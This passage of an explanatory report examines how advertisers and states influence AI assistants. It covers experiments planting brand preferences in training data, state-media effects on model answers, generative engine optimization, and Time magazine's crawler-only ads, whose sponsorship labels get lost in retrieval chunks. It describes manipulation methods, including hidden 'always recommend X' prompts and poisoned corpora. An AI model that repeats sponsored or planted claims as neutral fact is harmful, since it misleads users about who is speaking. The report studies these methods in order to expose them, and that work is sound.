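Graf and colleagues tried smaller amounts, using the pairs Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. They trained models of five sizes and measured how often each preferred the favored brand on questions that weren't in its training data. A score of 50% means no overall preference. The changes below are for their largest model, with 1.3 billion weights, compared with a model trained without the planted text. The token counts are derived from the length of its training.

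| Planted share of training text | Approximate tokens | Change before fine-tuning | Change after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 520,000 | +11.2 points | +2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 5.2 million | +18.7 points | +3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 52 million | +19.0 points | +2.6 points |

Before fine-tuning, half a million tokens were enough to move the model by 11 points. The amount of planted text also seems to matter more than its share of the corpus. The model with 65 million weights moved 9.5 points after training on about 260,000 planted tokens. The one with 709 million weights moved 11.1 points on about 284,000, although they made up only a tenth as large a share of its corpus. The match isn't always this close, since a model with 150 million weights moved 16 points on about 600,000. But the pattern looks more like the result for triggers than the vote-counting example would suggest. One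 reason may be that the web has few direct comparisons of Citroën and Renault, so there was little other text to offset the planted text.

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. The smallest model kept about 40% of its shift at the highest dose, while the largest kept less than 15%. The two or three points that remained in the largest model didn't grow when the researchers planted 100 times as much text. The test used three pairs of brands and 20 questions for each, so some of this may be chance. When the planted text had no labels marking the questions and answers, which makes it more like ordinary writing, the remaining effect in the largest model was −0.3 points.

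These results are less favorable to an advertiser than those of Zhang and colleagues, whose models had up to 7 billion weights. The two teams used different fine-tuning data, and it isn't clear which result would hold for a commercial assistant, which trains on far more text of both kinds.

Parikh's work on open models suggests why fine-tuning matters so much. When Parikh gave a pretrained model the start of a sentence recommending a good web browser, it continued with Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts. When the sentence was about a well-known browser, it continued with Chrome in 10. Pretraining had linked Firefox more with recommendations and Chrome more with fame. Preference optimization, a later stage of training, tended to favor brands that the pretrained model had been less likely to name. A bank could therefore spend heavily to become the name a pretrained model is most likely to give, then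 lose some of that advantage in later training.

### State media as a larger test

The best evidence that text can shift a model's general opinion comes from politics. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied news that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. The government produces a great deal of text, gives it away, and gets other outlets to repeat it. Nobody paid an AI developer to include the news in training data.

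They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for documents that shared long passages with this news. They found 3.1 million, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a filter that blocked those sites would have missed most of the copies.

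The researchers then further trained Llama 2, an open model whose original training data included little Chinese text, on the scripted articles. After 6,400 articles and ordinary fine-tuning in English, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a smaller effect, as did ordinary Chinese web pages. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model's answer was that China was a democracy and not an autocracy. The original model's answer was that it was an autocracy.

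Unlike a trigger, the 6,400 articles changed answers to many questions that people might ask. But the "almost 80%" is how often an answer was more favorable, so a slight improvement counts as much as a complete reversal. The model was also trained on the articles together, after the rest of its pretraining. This is closer to fine-tuning on documents that assert a claim than to scattering the same articles through trillions of tokens.

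Commercial models show signs of the same influence. GPT-3.5 answered questions about Chinese politics in both Chinese and English, and research assistants compared translated pairs of answers without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favorable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about half the time on questions unrelated to China. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US based LLMs* reports a similar comparison with GPT-5.5 across 38 countries. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its own language favored those in power. These comparisons can't fully separate the effect of state media from that of other differences between languages, such as what people in each country write on their own.

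Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats its key phrases consistently, and works in a language that is scarce in the training data. Advertisers can easily repeat their phrases consistently, but few can produce as much text as a government. A large bank writing in English would be unlikely to dominate the training text about savings, but a bank in a small country with its own language might have a better chance because there is less other text about its products.

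### Tracing an answer to its sources

If developers could trace an answer back to the documents behind it, they could check whether anyone had paid for those documents. One way to start is to test whether a model has memorized particular phrases. Waight and colleagues chose 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media, gave commercial models the first ten words, and counted how often the models supplied the rest. The rate ranged from 3% to almost 10%. Messing, a coauthor, later found substantially higher rates in newer models. A correct completion is good evidence that the phrase was in the training data, but not that it changed the views the model expresses. A failed completion doesn't show much, since models can't reproduce most of their training text word for word.

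Someone with access to the corpus can search it for documents that mention a brand, but the search may not explain why a model recommends that brand. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of replies from the preference optimization that had shifted one model's brand recommendations. The preferred reply named the brand that models ended up recommending in three pairs, and the rejected reply named it in one, so a search for paid documents about brands would have missed the cause. Training on these pairs also changed choices that didn't involve brands. When asked to choose a sauce, the model picked pesto 27% of the time before this stage and 67% afterward.

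Nobody could afford to retrain a large model without each suspect document in turn, but a standard statistical shortcut, the influence function, estimates what would happen. Let $f(\theta)$ be the log-probability that a model with weights $\theta$ recommends Bank A, let $\ell(z,\theta)$ be its prediction error on document $z$, and let $n$ be the number of documents. Removing $z$ changes $f$ by approximately

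$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z,\theta),$$

where $H$ is a matrix describing how the average error curves as the weights change. The change is large if learning from the document moves the weights in a direction that also affects the recommendation. For a model with 13 billion weights, $H$ has more than $10^{20}$ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training had finished finding the best weights, which isn't true of large language models.

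Even a perfect version of this test could give a misleading result. In the trigger experiments, 250 documents were enough and 500 also worked. Removing any one of the 500 would presumably leave the behavior intact, so the test would put each document's influence at about zero, although together they caused the behavior. The same problem would arise if a bank paid for 500 similar posts. To measure their joint effect, an investigator would have to remove them all at once, and so would already need to know which posts the bank had bought.

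Tracing is much more practical for text that an assistant retrieves while answering. Wu and Bao propose that any AI system carrying advertising should keep a record linking each token of its answer to the sources that contributed to it. The record covers material fetched for that question, including sponsored text. It would include a paid page that the assistant had just read, but not the posts the assistant learned from in training.

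### After the contract ends

Any effect of the posts lasts as long as the model stays in service, which can be years after the bank stops paying. Deleting the posts doesn't change a model already trained on them. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers can't easily remove one influence from a trained model without making the model worse. Further training on other text may weaken the effect, as it did with the trigger, but nobody has measured how quickly it would weaken a brand preference in a commercial assistant.

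Some laws now require developers to publish a summary of their training data, and a developer who knew about the payments could mention them there. Users still couldn't tell from the summary whether the bank's money had affected the answer they were reading.

The preference might also spread to other companies' models. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers used in preference optimization for Tulu 3, another developer's open model. Parikh found that this stage moved Tulu's picks toward the brands GPT-4o recommends by about 8 points, with a 90% interval from 2 to 14. The match is approximate because Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. If a model that had learned to favor the bank rated the answers used to train a second model, the second model could pick up the bias without training on any of the paid posts, and its developer would have no payment of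 its own to disclose.

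## Paid reviews, forum posts and optimization services

Paid content in training data takes a long time to affect an assistant's answers, and later training may undo most of the effect. A bank that wants results this month can pay for pages that assistants find when they search the web. This service, called generative engine optimization (GEO), includes honest editing of a client's own website, but also hidden promotion that American advertising rules already forbid.

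### What the firms sell

A GEO firm asks assistants the questions that a client's customers might ask, and records which brands and pages come up. It then writes new pages, publishes them on the client's own site and on outside sites that assistants often cite, such as Reddit, and asks again. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs this cycle from the websites and blogs of four such firms. One of the four, AirOps, raised $40 million in November 2025 at a valuation of $225 million.

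Businesses pay "substantial sums" to influence chatbots, according to PPC Land (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation but gives no prices. The Journal described how First Page Sage, a firm run by Evan Bailyn, puts what it calls a "brand authority statement" on at least ten websites, most of which belong to its other clients. If several company blogs call a hot tub "highest-rated for sciatica", that can be enough for ChatGPT to name it first when asked about hot tubs for sciatica. The clients are in effect trading praise, which would probably count as a material connection even if no money passed between them.

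Other sellers focus on publishers. LQ Digital, a marketing company, estimates that brands can directly influence 18.7% of AI citations, mostly through sites that earn affiliate commissions. The Next Web's *Baden Bower tracks 12,040 AI citations across six engines* describes a public relations firm's ranking of publications by how often AI services cite them. The services cited stories placed through "editorial relationships" 2.3 times as often as press releases about the same brands.

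Review sites are another target. Brands with active profiles on sites such as Trustpilot had a median citation rate of 75%, compared with 1% for brands without profiles, according to Seer Interactive's *Forbes Highlights Seer Research on How Review Profiles Influence AI Citations* (2026). The profiles can't explain the whole gap, because well-known companies are more likely to have both reviews and citations.

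### Honest pages and hidden payments

The bank could do some GEO without misleading anyone, for example by putting its interest rates in a clear table and stating the early withdrawal penalty where a crawler can read it. Wen and colleagues call optimization benign if the text stays true and verifiable, and malicious if it uses invented statistics, fake endorsements or commands to the model such as "always recommend X". They cite a Microsoft report about prompts hidden in "Summarize with AI" links, which steer assistants toward particular companies.

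This test leaves out payment. If a blogger praises the bank's account accurately and readers don't know the blogger was paid $1,000 to do it, the post would pass this test but probably fail the FTC's test for deception.

Companies also publish "best of" lists that include their own products. Minuttia and Convex Works' *Self-Promotional Content Data Study* put 18,084 questions about software to Google's search engine and five AI services. Between 34% and 47% of the lists cited in the responses were self-promotional. Of those, 87% ranked the company's own product first, and only 16% clearly disclosed the connection. Readers can probably guess who wrote a list when they see it on the company's blog, but they may not when they read an assistant's summary of it.

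*GEOHunter* documents a larger covert operation, a network of accounts in China. *GEOHunter* ordered two articles about a made-up company, then used the accounts that published them to find others. It studied 1,985 accounts and 466,357 articles that it classified as paid promotion. Many of the accounts posed as news outlets or experts. On Bilibili, a video platform that also carries articles, the median account had nine followers, so the articles were presumably meant for search engines and assistants. Recommendation lists grew from 16% of the promotion on the main Bilibili accounts in 2024 to 57% in 2025, as Chinese assistants began searching the web.

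### From a paid page to an answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant for the best savings account for a beginner. The search system scores pages by how well they match the question, and the model reads only the top few, perhaps ten. A vendor therefore has to get a page into that group and then get the model to recommend the client. Wen and colleagues describe firms that write many versions of a text, each worded to match a different question and containing added material that favors the client.

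Because of the cutoff, a page in tenth place may supply the bank that the assistant recommends, but it has no effect if it drops one place. Wen and colleagues reworded 30 questions without changing their meaning, altering about 13% of the words. GPT-5.4 cited a different set of sites for 83% of the questions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so for all of them. Some of this variation may be random, which the experiment couldn't measure because it didn't repeat questions with identical wording. Still, a vendor with 50 differently worded pages has a better chance of reaching the top ten than a bank with one.

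Disclosure of the payment can fail at several points. Some articles never mention the payment. Others disclose it in a banner or footer, which the software that extracts the main text may discard. Even if the notice reaches the model, the answer may omit it. Users could still find the notice by following the citation, but *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem* (Pachal, 2026) cites Pew research in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary on just 1% of visits.

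### Commercial disclosures on cited pages

In September 2026 GetCited, a Berlin agency, published a study of how often AI services cite pages that disclose a commercial interest. GetCited places comparison articles on media sites so that assistants will recommend its clients, and it benefits if companies believe such articles matter. The same data had appeared in May under the name of its partner, DataPulse Research.

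Rijo (2026) explains in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds* that the partners wrote 3,334 English questions about what to buy, from payroll software to pet insurance. An analytics company put the questions to three AI services in April. Software then opened the cited pages and flagged those with an affiliate notice, partner-content notice or advertising label, and those in the shopping sections of certain news sites. It flagged the pages behind 25.4% of 106,758 citations, and 86% of answers cited at least one flagged page.

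| Service | Citations with a commercial disclosure | Answers citing at least one such page | Answers based mostly on such pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 31.1% | 89% | 17% |
| Google AI Overviews | 23.6% | 77% | 10% |
| ChatGPT | 22.5% | 91% | 5% |

Most of the pages were affiliate content, which accounted for 21.4% of all citations. An affiliate site may earn a commission on every product it compares, so these figures don't mean that companies paid for a quarter of the recommendations. Only 2.9% of citations led to pages with partner-content notices, and at most 1.8% led to pages with advertising labels. Muck Rack, which sells software to public relations teams, reported a much lower figure of 0.3% for advertorials and other paid content, according to TechIntelPro. The gap probably comes mainly from how each company treats affiliate pages, and each company's figure suits its own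 business.

The 86% figure is less informative than it seems. ChatGPT's answers had an average of 19 checkable sources, so if 22.5% of citations were commercial and distributed at random, about 99% of those answers would contain at least one. The figure also excludes the one in six ChatGPT answers that had no checkable source, and including them would lower it to about 81%.

The study is good evidence that assistants rely heavily on pages that earn money from recommendations. It didn't measure whether those pages changed what the assistants recommended, and it couldn't count pages with undisclosed sponsorship. It also covers only shopping questions. In a US panel, 6.9% of ChatGPT conversations showed an intention to buy (Southern, 2026, *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel*).

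### How well it works

In the experiment closest to real use, *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) published web pages for 80 fictional brands, each with six products that had identical specifications and nearly identical prices. One product had a plain description and plain reviews, and each of the other five had text rewritten by a different GEO method. The product rewritten by a method called CORE ranked first for 76.3% of the brands in ChatGPT, 67.5% in Grok and 66.3% in Gemini, compared with the 16.7% expected by chance.

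CORE had an advantage because the researchers had tuned it using ChatGPT's rankings. A Claude model that received the text directly put CORE's product last on average. More importantly, the researchers gave the assistants the addresses of all six pages, so the experiment didn't test whether an assistant would find them. Another method adds statistics to a page. An automated check flagged all 80 descriptions produced with this method for numbers that the specifications contradicted or didn't support, so a company could publish false claims by carelessly using a published GEO method.

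Rewriting product pages can also lead assistants to recommend flawed products. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, tested 22 ways for sellers to rewrite their pages and raised the rate at which assistants recommended such products by up to 83.2 percentage points. Simpler techniques often fail. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the research, describes a test on shopping questions in which ten of 15 techniques had no effect or did harm.

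Results in real use are more modest. *GEOHunter* tested nine American and Chinese assistants by asking for recommendations in categories that the Chinese network was targeting. The network's accounts had written 4.5% of the cited pages that could be opened. Including copies on other sites raised this to 7.2%. Counting every page that named a client raised it to 20%, but some of those pages were genuine coverage. On a second set of questions, assistants named the network's client in 52% of answers and the leading brand in 68%. Clients with more articles didn't get named more often.

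For one client, a bicycle brand, 188 accounts published 1,185 articles. Many of the articles described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens" among bicycle makers, with the client as king. Baidu's assistant repeated this claim in two of three attempts. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the client's title to commercial promotion.

In March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service that got major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category within days. A fictitious product is easy to promote this way because nothing else on the web contradicts the paid articles. Nick Koudas, a computer scientist quoted by the Journal, said an AI is harder to influence on subjects it already has a lot of information about. One of Bailyn's clients wanted ChatGPT to stop describing the client as based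 in China, but major news outlets had already reported that it was. Similarly, 19 of 25 answers about a stock-advisory client of the Chinese network mentioned the client's regulatory penalty.

Being unknown doesn't always help a brand, though. *Some Brands On ChatGPT’s Cited Pages Still Got Few Mentions* (Southern, 2026) reports that brands ChatGPT rarely named without searching were also named less often when it did search, even if the cited pages covered them. A model's training may therefore limit the effect of a paid page.

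### What has changed since

OpenAI told the Journal that it works to detect and disrupt low-credibility sources, and Google said that its ranking systems and filters protect against manipulation. Neither announced a new measure, according to PPC Land's account of their replies, but the sources that assistants cite have changed. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from about 60% to 10% in mid-September 2025, according to TMCnet (2026). Seer Interactive's *The Listicle Window Is Closing in AI Search* reports that citations of "best of" lists fell 30% in a month while Wikipedia and Reddit gained. *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that government and research sites had risen in ChatGPT's American citations by October 2026. The companies may have given less weight to sources that marketers target, but these counts can't show why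 the citations changed.

Vendors have adapted too. Rankings made up 50% of article titles on the Chinese network's main Bilibili accounts in December 2025 but only 18% in September 2026, while titles phrased as buyers' questions became more common. In early September, the bicycle brand's campaign switched mostly from rankings to other kinds of article. Many were presented as corrections that called rankings or AI answers misleading and then explained the brand's "real" standing.

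### Does hidden promotion beat labeled advertising?

Wen, Zhang and colleagues argue that it does. A company that puts its message in apparently neutral articles benefits from a trust that readers don't give labeled ads. Companies that hide their motives therefore do better, and others copy them. This is a form of adverse selection, which the economist George Akerlof described in the used-car market, where owners of good cars stop selling if buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. Wen, Zhang and colleagues make the argument in a few sentences and offer no data.

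Some evidence suggests that disclosure rules for ads may push companies toward hidden influence. Buying a labeled ad usually doesn't get a company into the answer, so a company that wants to be there has to find another way. SE Ranking, a marketing software company, tested 50,006 commercial prompts and found that 96% of ChatGPT's advertisers didn't appear among the sources for the answer beside their ad (Bernstein, 2026, *You can buy the slot. You cannot buy the citation*). Hidden influencer advertising in Germany also grew when disclosure rules tightened.

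But labels can help advertisers, as they did on Zomato's restaurant app. Hidden promotion is also unreliable, as the Chinese clients' results show. And GetCited's figures suggest that disclosing a commission doesn't keep a page out of AI answers. If the assistant leaves out the disclosure, users can't tell an affiliate site that discloses its commissions from one that hides them, so hiding the payment gains nothing at that stage. The argument is therefore more convincing as a comparison between paid articles and ad slots than as a claim that hiding payment always works better.

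A badly designed remedy could discourage disclosure. Wen, Zhang and colleagues want assistants to label answers whose sources contain clear commercial signals, such as a sponsored-link tag. Most of those signals come from publishers who follow the rules. If labels made users trust an answer less, these publishers would have a reason to remove the tags, while covert posters would be unaffected. The proposal also includes penalties for hidden promotion, which would offset that incentive if assistants could detect the promotion. *GEOHunter* suggests looking for accounts that copy one another's titles or post about the same client on the same day, because individual articles look ordinary.

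### Who already has a duty

Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, the blogger and the forum poster should disclose that the bank paid them, and the bank should tell them to do so. The agency's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, bans some practices outright and allows civil penalties for knowing violations. A business may not write, buy or sell reviews by people who don't exist or never used the product. It also may not pay for reviews on condition that they are positive, even if it discloses the payment. It can still reward customers for reviews if the customers are free to write negative ones.

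The rule also forbids a business from passing off a website it controls as an independent source of opinions on products like its own. A software company that ranks itself first on its own branded blog probably doesn't violate this ban, but it probably would if it published the same list on a site with an invented name and didn't mention who owned it.

Forum posts are harder to classify. The ban on paying for positive reviews applies to sites that exist at least partly to collect reviews, which may not include general discussion forums. But a paid poster who pretends to be a customer may be giving a fake testimonial, which the rule also covers.

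None of this clearly binds the developer whose assistant reads the post, because the developer didn't write, buy or sell it. The developer could still deceive users through its own statements, for instance by promising that its recommendations rely only on independent sources. Wen, Zhang and colleagues want policymakers to extend FTC-style disclosure rules to AI answers and to make clear that hidden commercial influence on those answers can be deceptive.

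## Time magazine's advertisements for AI agents

Time magazine openly sells something similar to the Chinese network's articles, which work only if nobody notices that they are paid for. On July 28, 2026, it began putting advertisements into a version of its pages that AI crawlers and agents receive and human readers don't. The first buyers were Ally Bank, an American online bank, and the Project Management Institute, a professional association. Each ad is labeled as sponsored content and names the advertiser, but a person who reads the AI's answer may never see that label.

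A few months earlier, in May, Time began to block bots by default and admit only those on an approved list, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. In June it began making copies of its pages in Markdown, a plain-text format without design or images, hoping assistants would read them more easily and mention Time more often. On most days Time now gets more visits from bots, which don't see banner ads, than from people.

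Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents* describes how Time sells these ads. The advertiser supplies a brief, and the advertising technology company Mobian turns it into a list of questions and answers, which the advertiser approves. Time sells one ad per Markdown page. Buyers can choose a subject, a range of dates, or one of the magazine's lists (such as the Time100), which attract a lot of bots. Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, says the ads cost more than ordinary ones, but he won't give prices.

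Howard also told Marketing Brew (*Some companies are using ads to influence AI agents*) that, according to Ally's own data, people who reached the bank through an AI service were more likely than others to become customers. That would make even a small change in assistants' answers about Ally worth paying for.

### What each crawler receives

Every browser and crawler sends a website a short line of text, the user-agent string, to identify itself. Kin Lane, who writes about software interfaces, requested the same Time pages under many different names and published the results on August 3. Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, found that Time's servers choose the page by who seems to be asking:

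| Name on the request | What the server sent |
|---|---|
| Chrome, a browser | The ordinary page |
| OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Perplexity's crawlers and agents | A Markdown page, with an ad on about a quarter of them |
| Google's and Bing's crawlers | The ordinary page |
| Common Crawl's and Meta's crawlers | An error message |

Time's site serves the ads to OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, as well as to its search crawler and the agent that opens a page when a ChatGPT user asks about it. The same ad can therefore affect an answer today or end up in a training corpus. Google gets the ordinary page even when the request names its AI training crawler.

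Lane also found that Time serves its pages and the ads to Anthropic's crawlers, which contradicts its published policy. Time's llms.txt file, which is meant to specify what AI systems may use, allows only OpenAI, Perplexity and two other companies.

Lane's first results were partly wrong. Lane used curl, a common tool for requesting web pages, and got error messages when sending requests as GPTBot or as the agents that open pages for ChatGPT and Claude users. The errors suggested that Time was keeping its text out of training and serving ads only to search crawlers, and Lane built a theory about Time's strategy on them. When Lane later sent the same requests from a Python program, it received the Markdown pages and the ads. Lane concluded that the errors had come from using curl, not from Time's policy. The likely reason is that each program opens encrypted connections differently, and the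 company that delivers Time's pages refuses visitors that call themselves bots but connect like a simple script.

Two days later Schmalbach (2026), in *TIME Is Serving AI Bots a Different Website, With Ads Built In*, reported the same errors for two of OpenAI's bots and also mistook them for a policy. The rest of Schmalbach's audit agrees with Lane's about the mechanism. For an article about sleep, Time sent 303 kilobytes to a browser and 13 kilobytes to Anthropic's crawler. The Register, a technology news site, repeated the tests and got the same result, according to MarTech's *Time’s AI-only ads may be marketing’s next frontier*.

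All of these tests used imitation crawlers, and Time could treat real ones differently. But Time and Mobian say publicly that they serve ads to agents, and a server that detected a fake crawler would be more likely to block it than to send it an ad.

### Inside the ad

Ally's ad opens with a label and a short description of the bank. It then gives two tables of facts with a column for sources, a list of claims about the brand, seven questions with answers, another block of questions and answers formatted for software, and legal disclaimers. One of the questions is "What bank is best for everyday spending and saving?" Lane points out that people ask assistants this question but would not ask a news magazine. The answers name Ally first and are vague about its competitors. The links in the source column go through Time's domain to Ally's website.

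The ad comes after the headline and before the article. On the pages with ads that Lane measured, it made up between 41% and 70% of the text the crawler received. The Project Management Institute's ad took up 20 kilobytes on pages that totaled 30. An assistant that read only the first 10 kilobytes would get the headline and ad text but none of the article.

The ad comes with a new identification number each time a crawler requests a page, so Mobian can count each request as a separate viewing. Lane's and Schmalbach's test requests also received numbers, so the totals may include them unless Mobian removes them. The count shows that a program fetched the ad, but not that any assistant used it.

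### How the label gets lost

Search systems often store a page in pieces, score each piece against the user's question, and give the model the ones that match best. Lane's main objection to Time's format is that the label is at the top of a long ad, so pieces cut from further down don't include it.

Take a 20-kilobyte ad with a label only at its head, and suppose the system cuts pages into pieces of 2 kilobytes. That size is only illustrative, since AI companies use different ones and rarely publish them, but it comes to roughly 500 tokens, the size Lane uses to test documents. The ad then fills

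$$\frac{20}{2} = 10$$

pieces. The first has the label and the other nine don't. If the rest of the page is a 10-kilobyte article, it adds five more pieces. The system now holds 14 unlabeled pieces of text from time.com, and an advertiser wrote nine of them.

If the system gave the model three of the ad's ten pieces at random, there would be a 70% chance that none of them had the label. A real system picks the pieces that match the question, which could make the model even less likely to see the label. If someone asks whether Ally accepts cash deposits, the system would look for the piece with the answer, which may be well below the label.

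Some things could reduce the loss. Howard told Marketing Brew that a notice also marks the end of the ad. If that notice made clear that the text above it was advertising, eight pieces would be unlabeled instead of nine. A smaller ad of 4 kilobytes would have only one unlabeled piece. An assistant that opens the whole page at a user's request also gets the label, since 30 kilobytes is short for a current model. The assistant must then decide whether to mention the label in its answer. Fast Company Middle East's *The next ad market may be built for machines* points out that no settled standard requires it to.

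Time also puts hidden markers in the page's code before and after each ad, so a crawler could easily recognize the ad and either remove it or attach the label to every piece of it. According to Lane, no AI company had said by early August that its systems look for the markers.

### Perplexity's block

Less than two weeks after the launch became public, the AI search company Perplexity confirmed that it was keeping the ads from influencing its search index. Its spokesman, Jesse Dwyer, called the ads "deceptive advertising" and warned that publishers who use them could lose standing in the index. Digiday's *Perplexity blocks Time’s ads served to AI agents, calling them ‘deceptive’* reports that the company didn't answer questions about what it means by deceptive or how it blocks the ads.

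Perplexity is also Time's business partner and licenses its content. Howard said in September that Time had met with Perplexity, shown it the Markdown page next to the ordinary one, and hadn't changed its position. Howard added in The Media Copilot's podcast interview *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026) that Perplexity's crawlers were still visiting as often as before.

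Perplexity's critics and supporters both use the word "cloaking", which means showing a search engine's crawler one page and human visitors another. Google has long penalized websites for cloaking, because people would click on a result and find something other than what Google had indexed. Time sends different text from the same address depending on who requests it, which fits the usual definition. Lane suspects this is why Google's crawler gets the ordinary page.

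The plain-text format is harmless, because the copy contains the same information as the designed article. Time could also argue that it sells different ads to different audiences, since human readers see ads that crawlers don't. But a person who sees a banner ad can judge it as an ad, while a person whose answer draws on Ally's text never sees that text. A user who follows the assistant's citation to the page won't find Ally's claim there either. Schmalbach searched the human versions for "Ally Bank" and found nothing.

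Time and Mobian reply that the ads are labeled, factual and easy to ignore. Howard calls the format "the most transparent and cleanest way" to give a crawler the information. Jonah Goodhart, Mobian's chief executive, told Digiday that a model "can weigh that information and use it or not". He also said that people get worse answers when models have wrong facts about brands.

The last point is fair for some questions. If an assistant would wrongly tell users that Ally doesn't take cash deposits, a correction from Ally helps them, whoever paid for it. The point is less convincing when a user asks which bank is best, because the user wants a comparison and the text comes from one of the banks being compared. Accurate facts can also mislead. The Project Management Institute says in its ad that certified project managers earn 16% more than others. That may be true, but certified managers may also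 have more experience, so the difference doesn't show that the certificate raises pay.

Ally could publish all of these facts on its own website. Paying Time puts them on a site that assistants may trust more than a bank's, and Howard lists Time's "domain authority" as one of the selling points. The lost label is therefore serious, because without it the bank's description of itself looks like Time's reporting.

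The argument that models are free to ignore the ads also creates a problem for the people selling them, because nobody would have a reason to buy an ad if every assistant saw the label and disregarded it. Pete Pachal, who hosts the podcast, raised this problem with Howard. The ads could still be worth buying if assistants used the factual parts and told users the source, but neither Time nor Mobian can make assistants do this.

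The FTC's test for deception focuses on what reasonable consumers understand, and consumers see neither the ad nor its label. Time discloses the sponsor to the crawler. It is unclear whether that fulfills any duty to the crawler's users, because the companies that run the assistants decide what happens to the label after that.

Perplexity could have removed the ads without threatening Time's standing, since the markers show exactly where they begin and end. A penalty for labeled ads might persuade some publishers to drop their labels, as might the proposal to label answers that rely on sponsored pages. But a search company that only removed the ads would give publishers little reason to stop including them.

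### Evidence that the ads work

Mobian measures the results of its own ads. It first asks the major AI models dozens of questions to find where they omit the brand or describe it unfavorably or inaccurately. Once the ad is running, it asks AI search engines the ad's questions and tracks scores for visibility, favorability and accuracy. In August Goodhart described reactions to the ads as "extremely positive" but gave no figures.

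The ad is most likely to influence answers to questions taken from it, so high scores on those questions wouldn't show that it changes answers to questions people phrase themselves. The scores could also rise because Ally ran a television campaign or a developer released a new model.

A better test would compare ChatGPT with Google's Gemini, because Google's crawlers don't receive the ads. Suppose ChatGPT named Ally in 30% of its answers about online banks before the campaign and 36% during it, while Gemini went from 30% to 34%. ChatGPT's figure would probably have risen four points without the ads, so the ads might explain the other two. Anyone could run this comparison without Time's help, though ChatGPT and Gemini can each change for reasons that don't affect the other. Time could run a better test by leaving the ad off a random half of its pages and comparing how often assistants repeat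 the ad's wording when they cite pages with and without it.

No independent measurement of the effect seems to have appeared by December 2026. Evidence from paid articles and rewritten product pages suggests the effect could be large for an unknown product and small for a bank that people have already written a lot about.

Howard believes the ads have a lasting effect because AI systems keep what they collect. As evidence, he told The Media Copilot that some Time articles get more visits from AI services than citations in AI answers. "So clearly they’re storing the information," he said. His conclusion doesn't follow if Time's citation figures come from a sample of questions, as such figures often do, because a sample misses most of the answers that real users see. AI search services do store copies of pages, but a service can replace its copy the next time its crawler visits, and the ad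 would disappear with the old copy.

Goodhart makes the bigger claim that "when you influence ChatGPT, you're influencing potentially all of ChatGPT". That could be true of training, but when an assistant searches the web, the search has to find that page and select part of the ad again for every question. According to Fast Company Middle East, Ally has bought a chance of appearing, with no guaranteed placement.

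### Other AI companies and other sellers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have taken a public position on Time's ads. Howard's podcast interview lists OpenAI's view among its topics, but that is Time's account of it. Montti (2026) reports in *Google's Mueller Shares Their Experience With Markdown For AI SEO* that John Mueller of Google talked in August about testing Markdown files for AI crawlers, but Mueller's test concerned the format, not advertising in it.

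OpenAI and Google have a commercial reason to object, because they also sell ads and Time is selling access to the same users. The ads could also influence Claude despite Anthropic's promise that advertisers won't. Some unnamed developers of AI agents worry that such ads could steer an agent's decisions, or even get it to take actions, without the user knowing. The source for their concern is Le Fil IA's *Pourquoi les éditeurs ajoutent des publicités invisibles destinées aux agents IA* (2026), a machine-written French summary of a report by The Information.

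Time has continued to sell the ads despite Perplexity's block. By the end of October, it had held more than 30 meetings with interested brands, and several new advertisers were preparing campaigns, according to the same summary.

Oasy, a startup in Amsterdam, offers any publisher the closest equivalent to Time's ads. Its software detects AI bots and shows them a sponsored message that human readers don't see. Publishers get the software free, and advertisers pay according to the number of bot visits. Time and Mobian say that Time was the first publisher to sell ads aimed at AI agents, but another publisher may have done so earlier. The Media Copilot's *Can publishers sell ads to bots?* (2026) discloses that the podcast's website had been running Oasy for "several months" by mid-September.

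Oasy's co-founder, Choy Travers, accepts that the practice resembles cloaking. His solution to the lost label is to keep each message short enough to stay in one piece with its disclosure. If an AI company then removes the label, he considers the company responsible. Travers also admits that advertisers can't trace sales to the ads, which he compares to motorway billboards.

Other publishers have adopted the machine-readable pages, but none is publicly known to have put ads in them. The Economist is testing such pages, according to Digiday's *How Time and others are rebuilding parts of the web*. USA Today Co. is also testing them and hopes they will attract licensing deals, Guaglione (2026) reports in *USA Today Co. is reformatting content to attract more AI licensing deals*. Publishers that have built these pages have already done much of the work needed to sell ads in them.

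Lane has tried to design a more honest version. After the audit, he discovered that crawlers couldn't see any of the 220 ads on his own websites. His *Every Ad On My Network Was Invisible To Agents* (2026) sets out rules for ads that crawlers could read. Browsers and crawlers must be able to get the same document from the same address, ads may take up no more than 15% of it, and every 500-token piece that contains advertising must name the sponsor. But a piece can name its sponsor without saying that it is an ad. Ally's answers all begin with the bank's name, so many of Time's unlabeled pieces would meet the sponsor rule.

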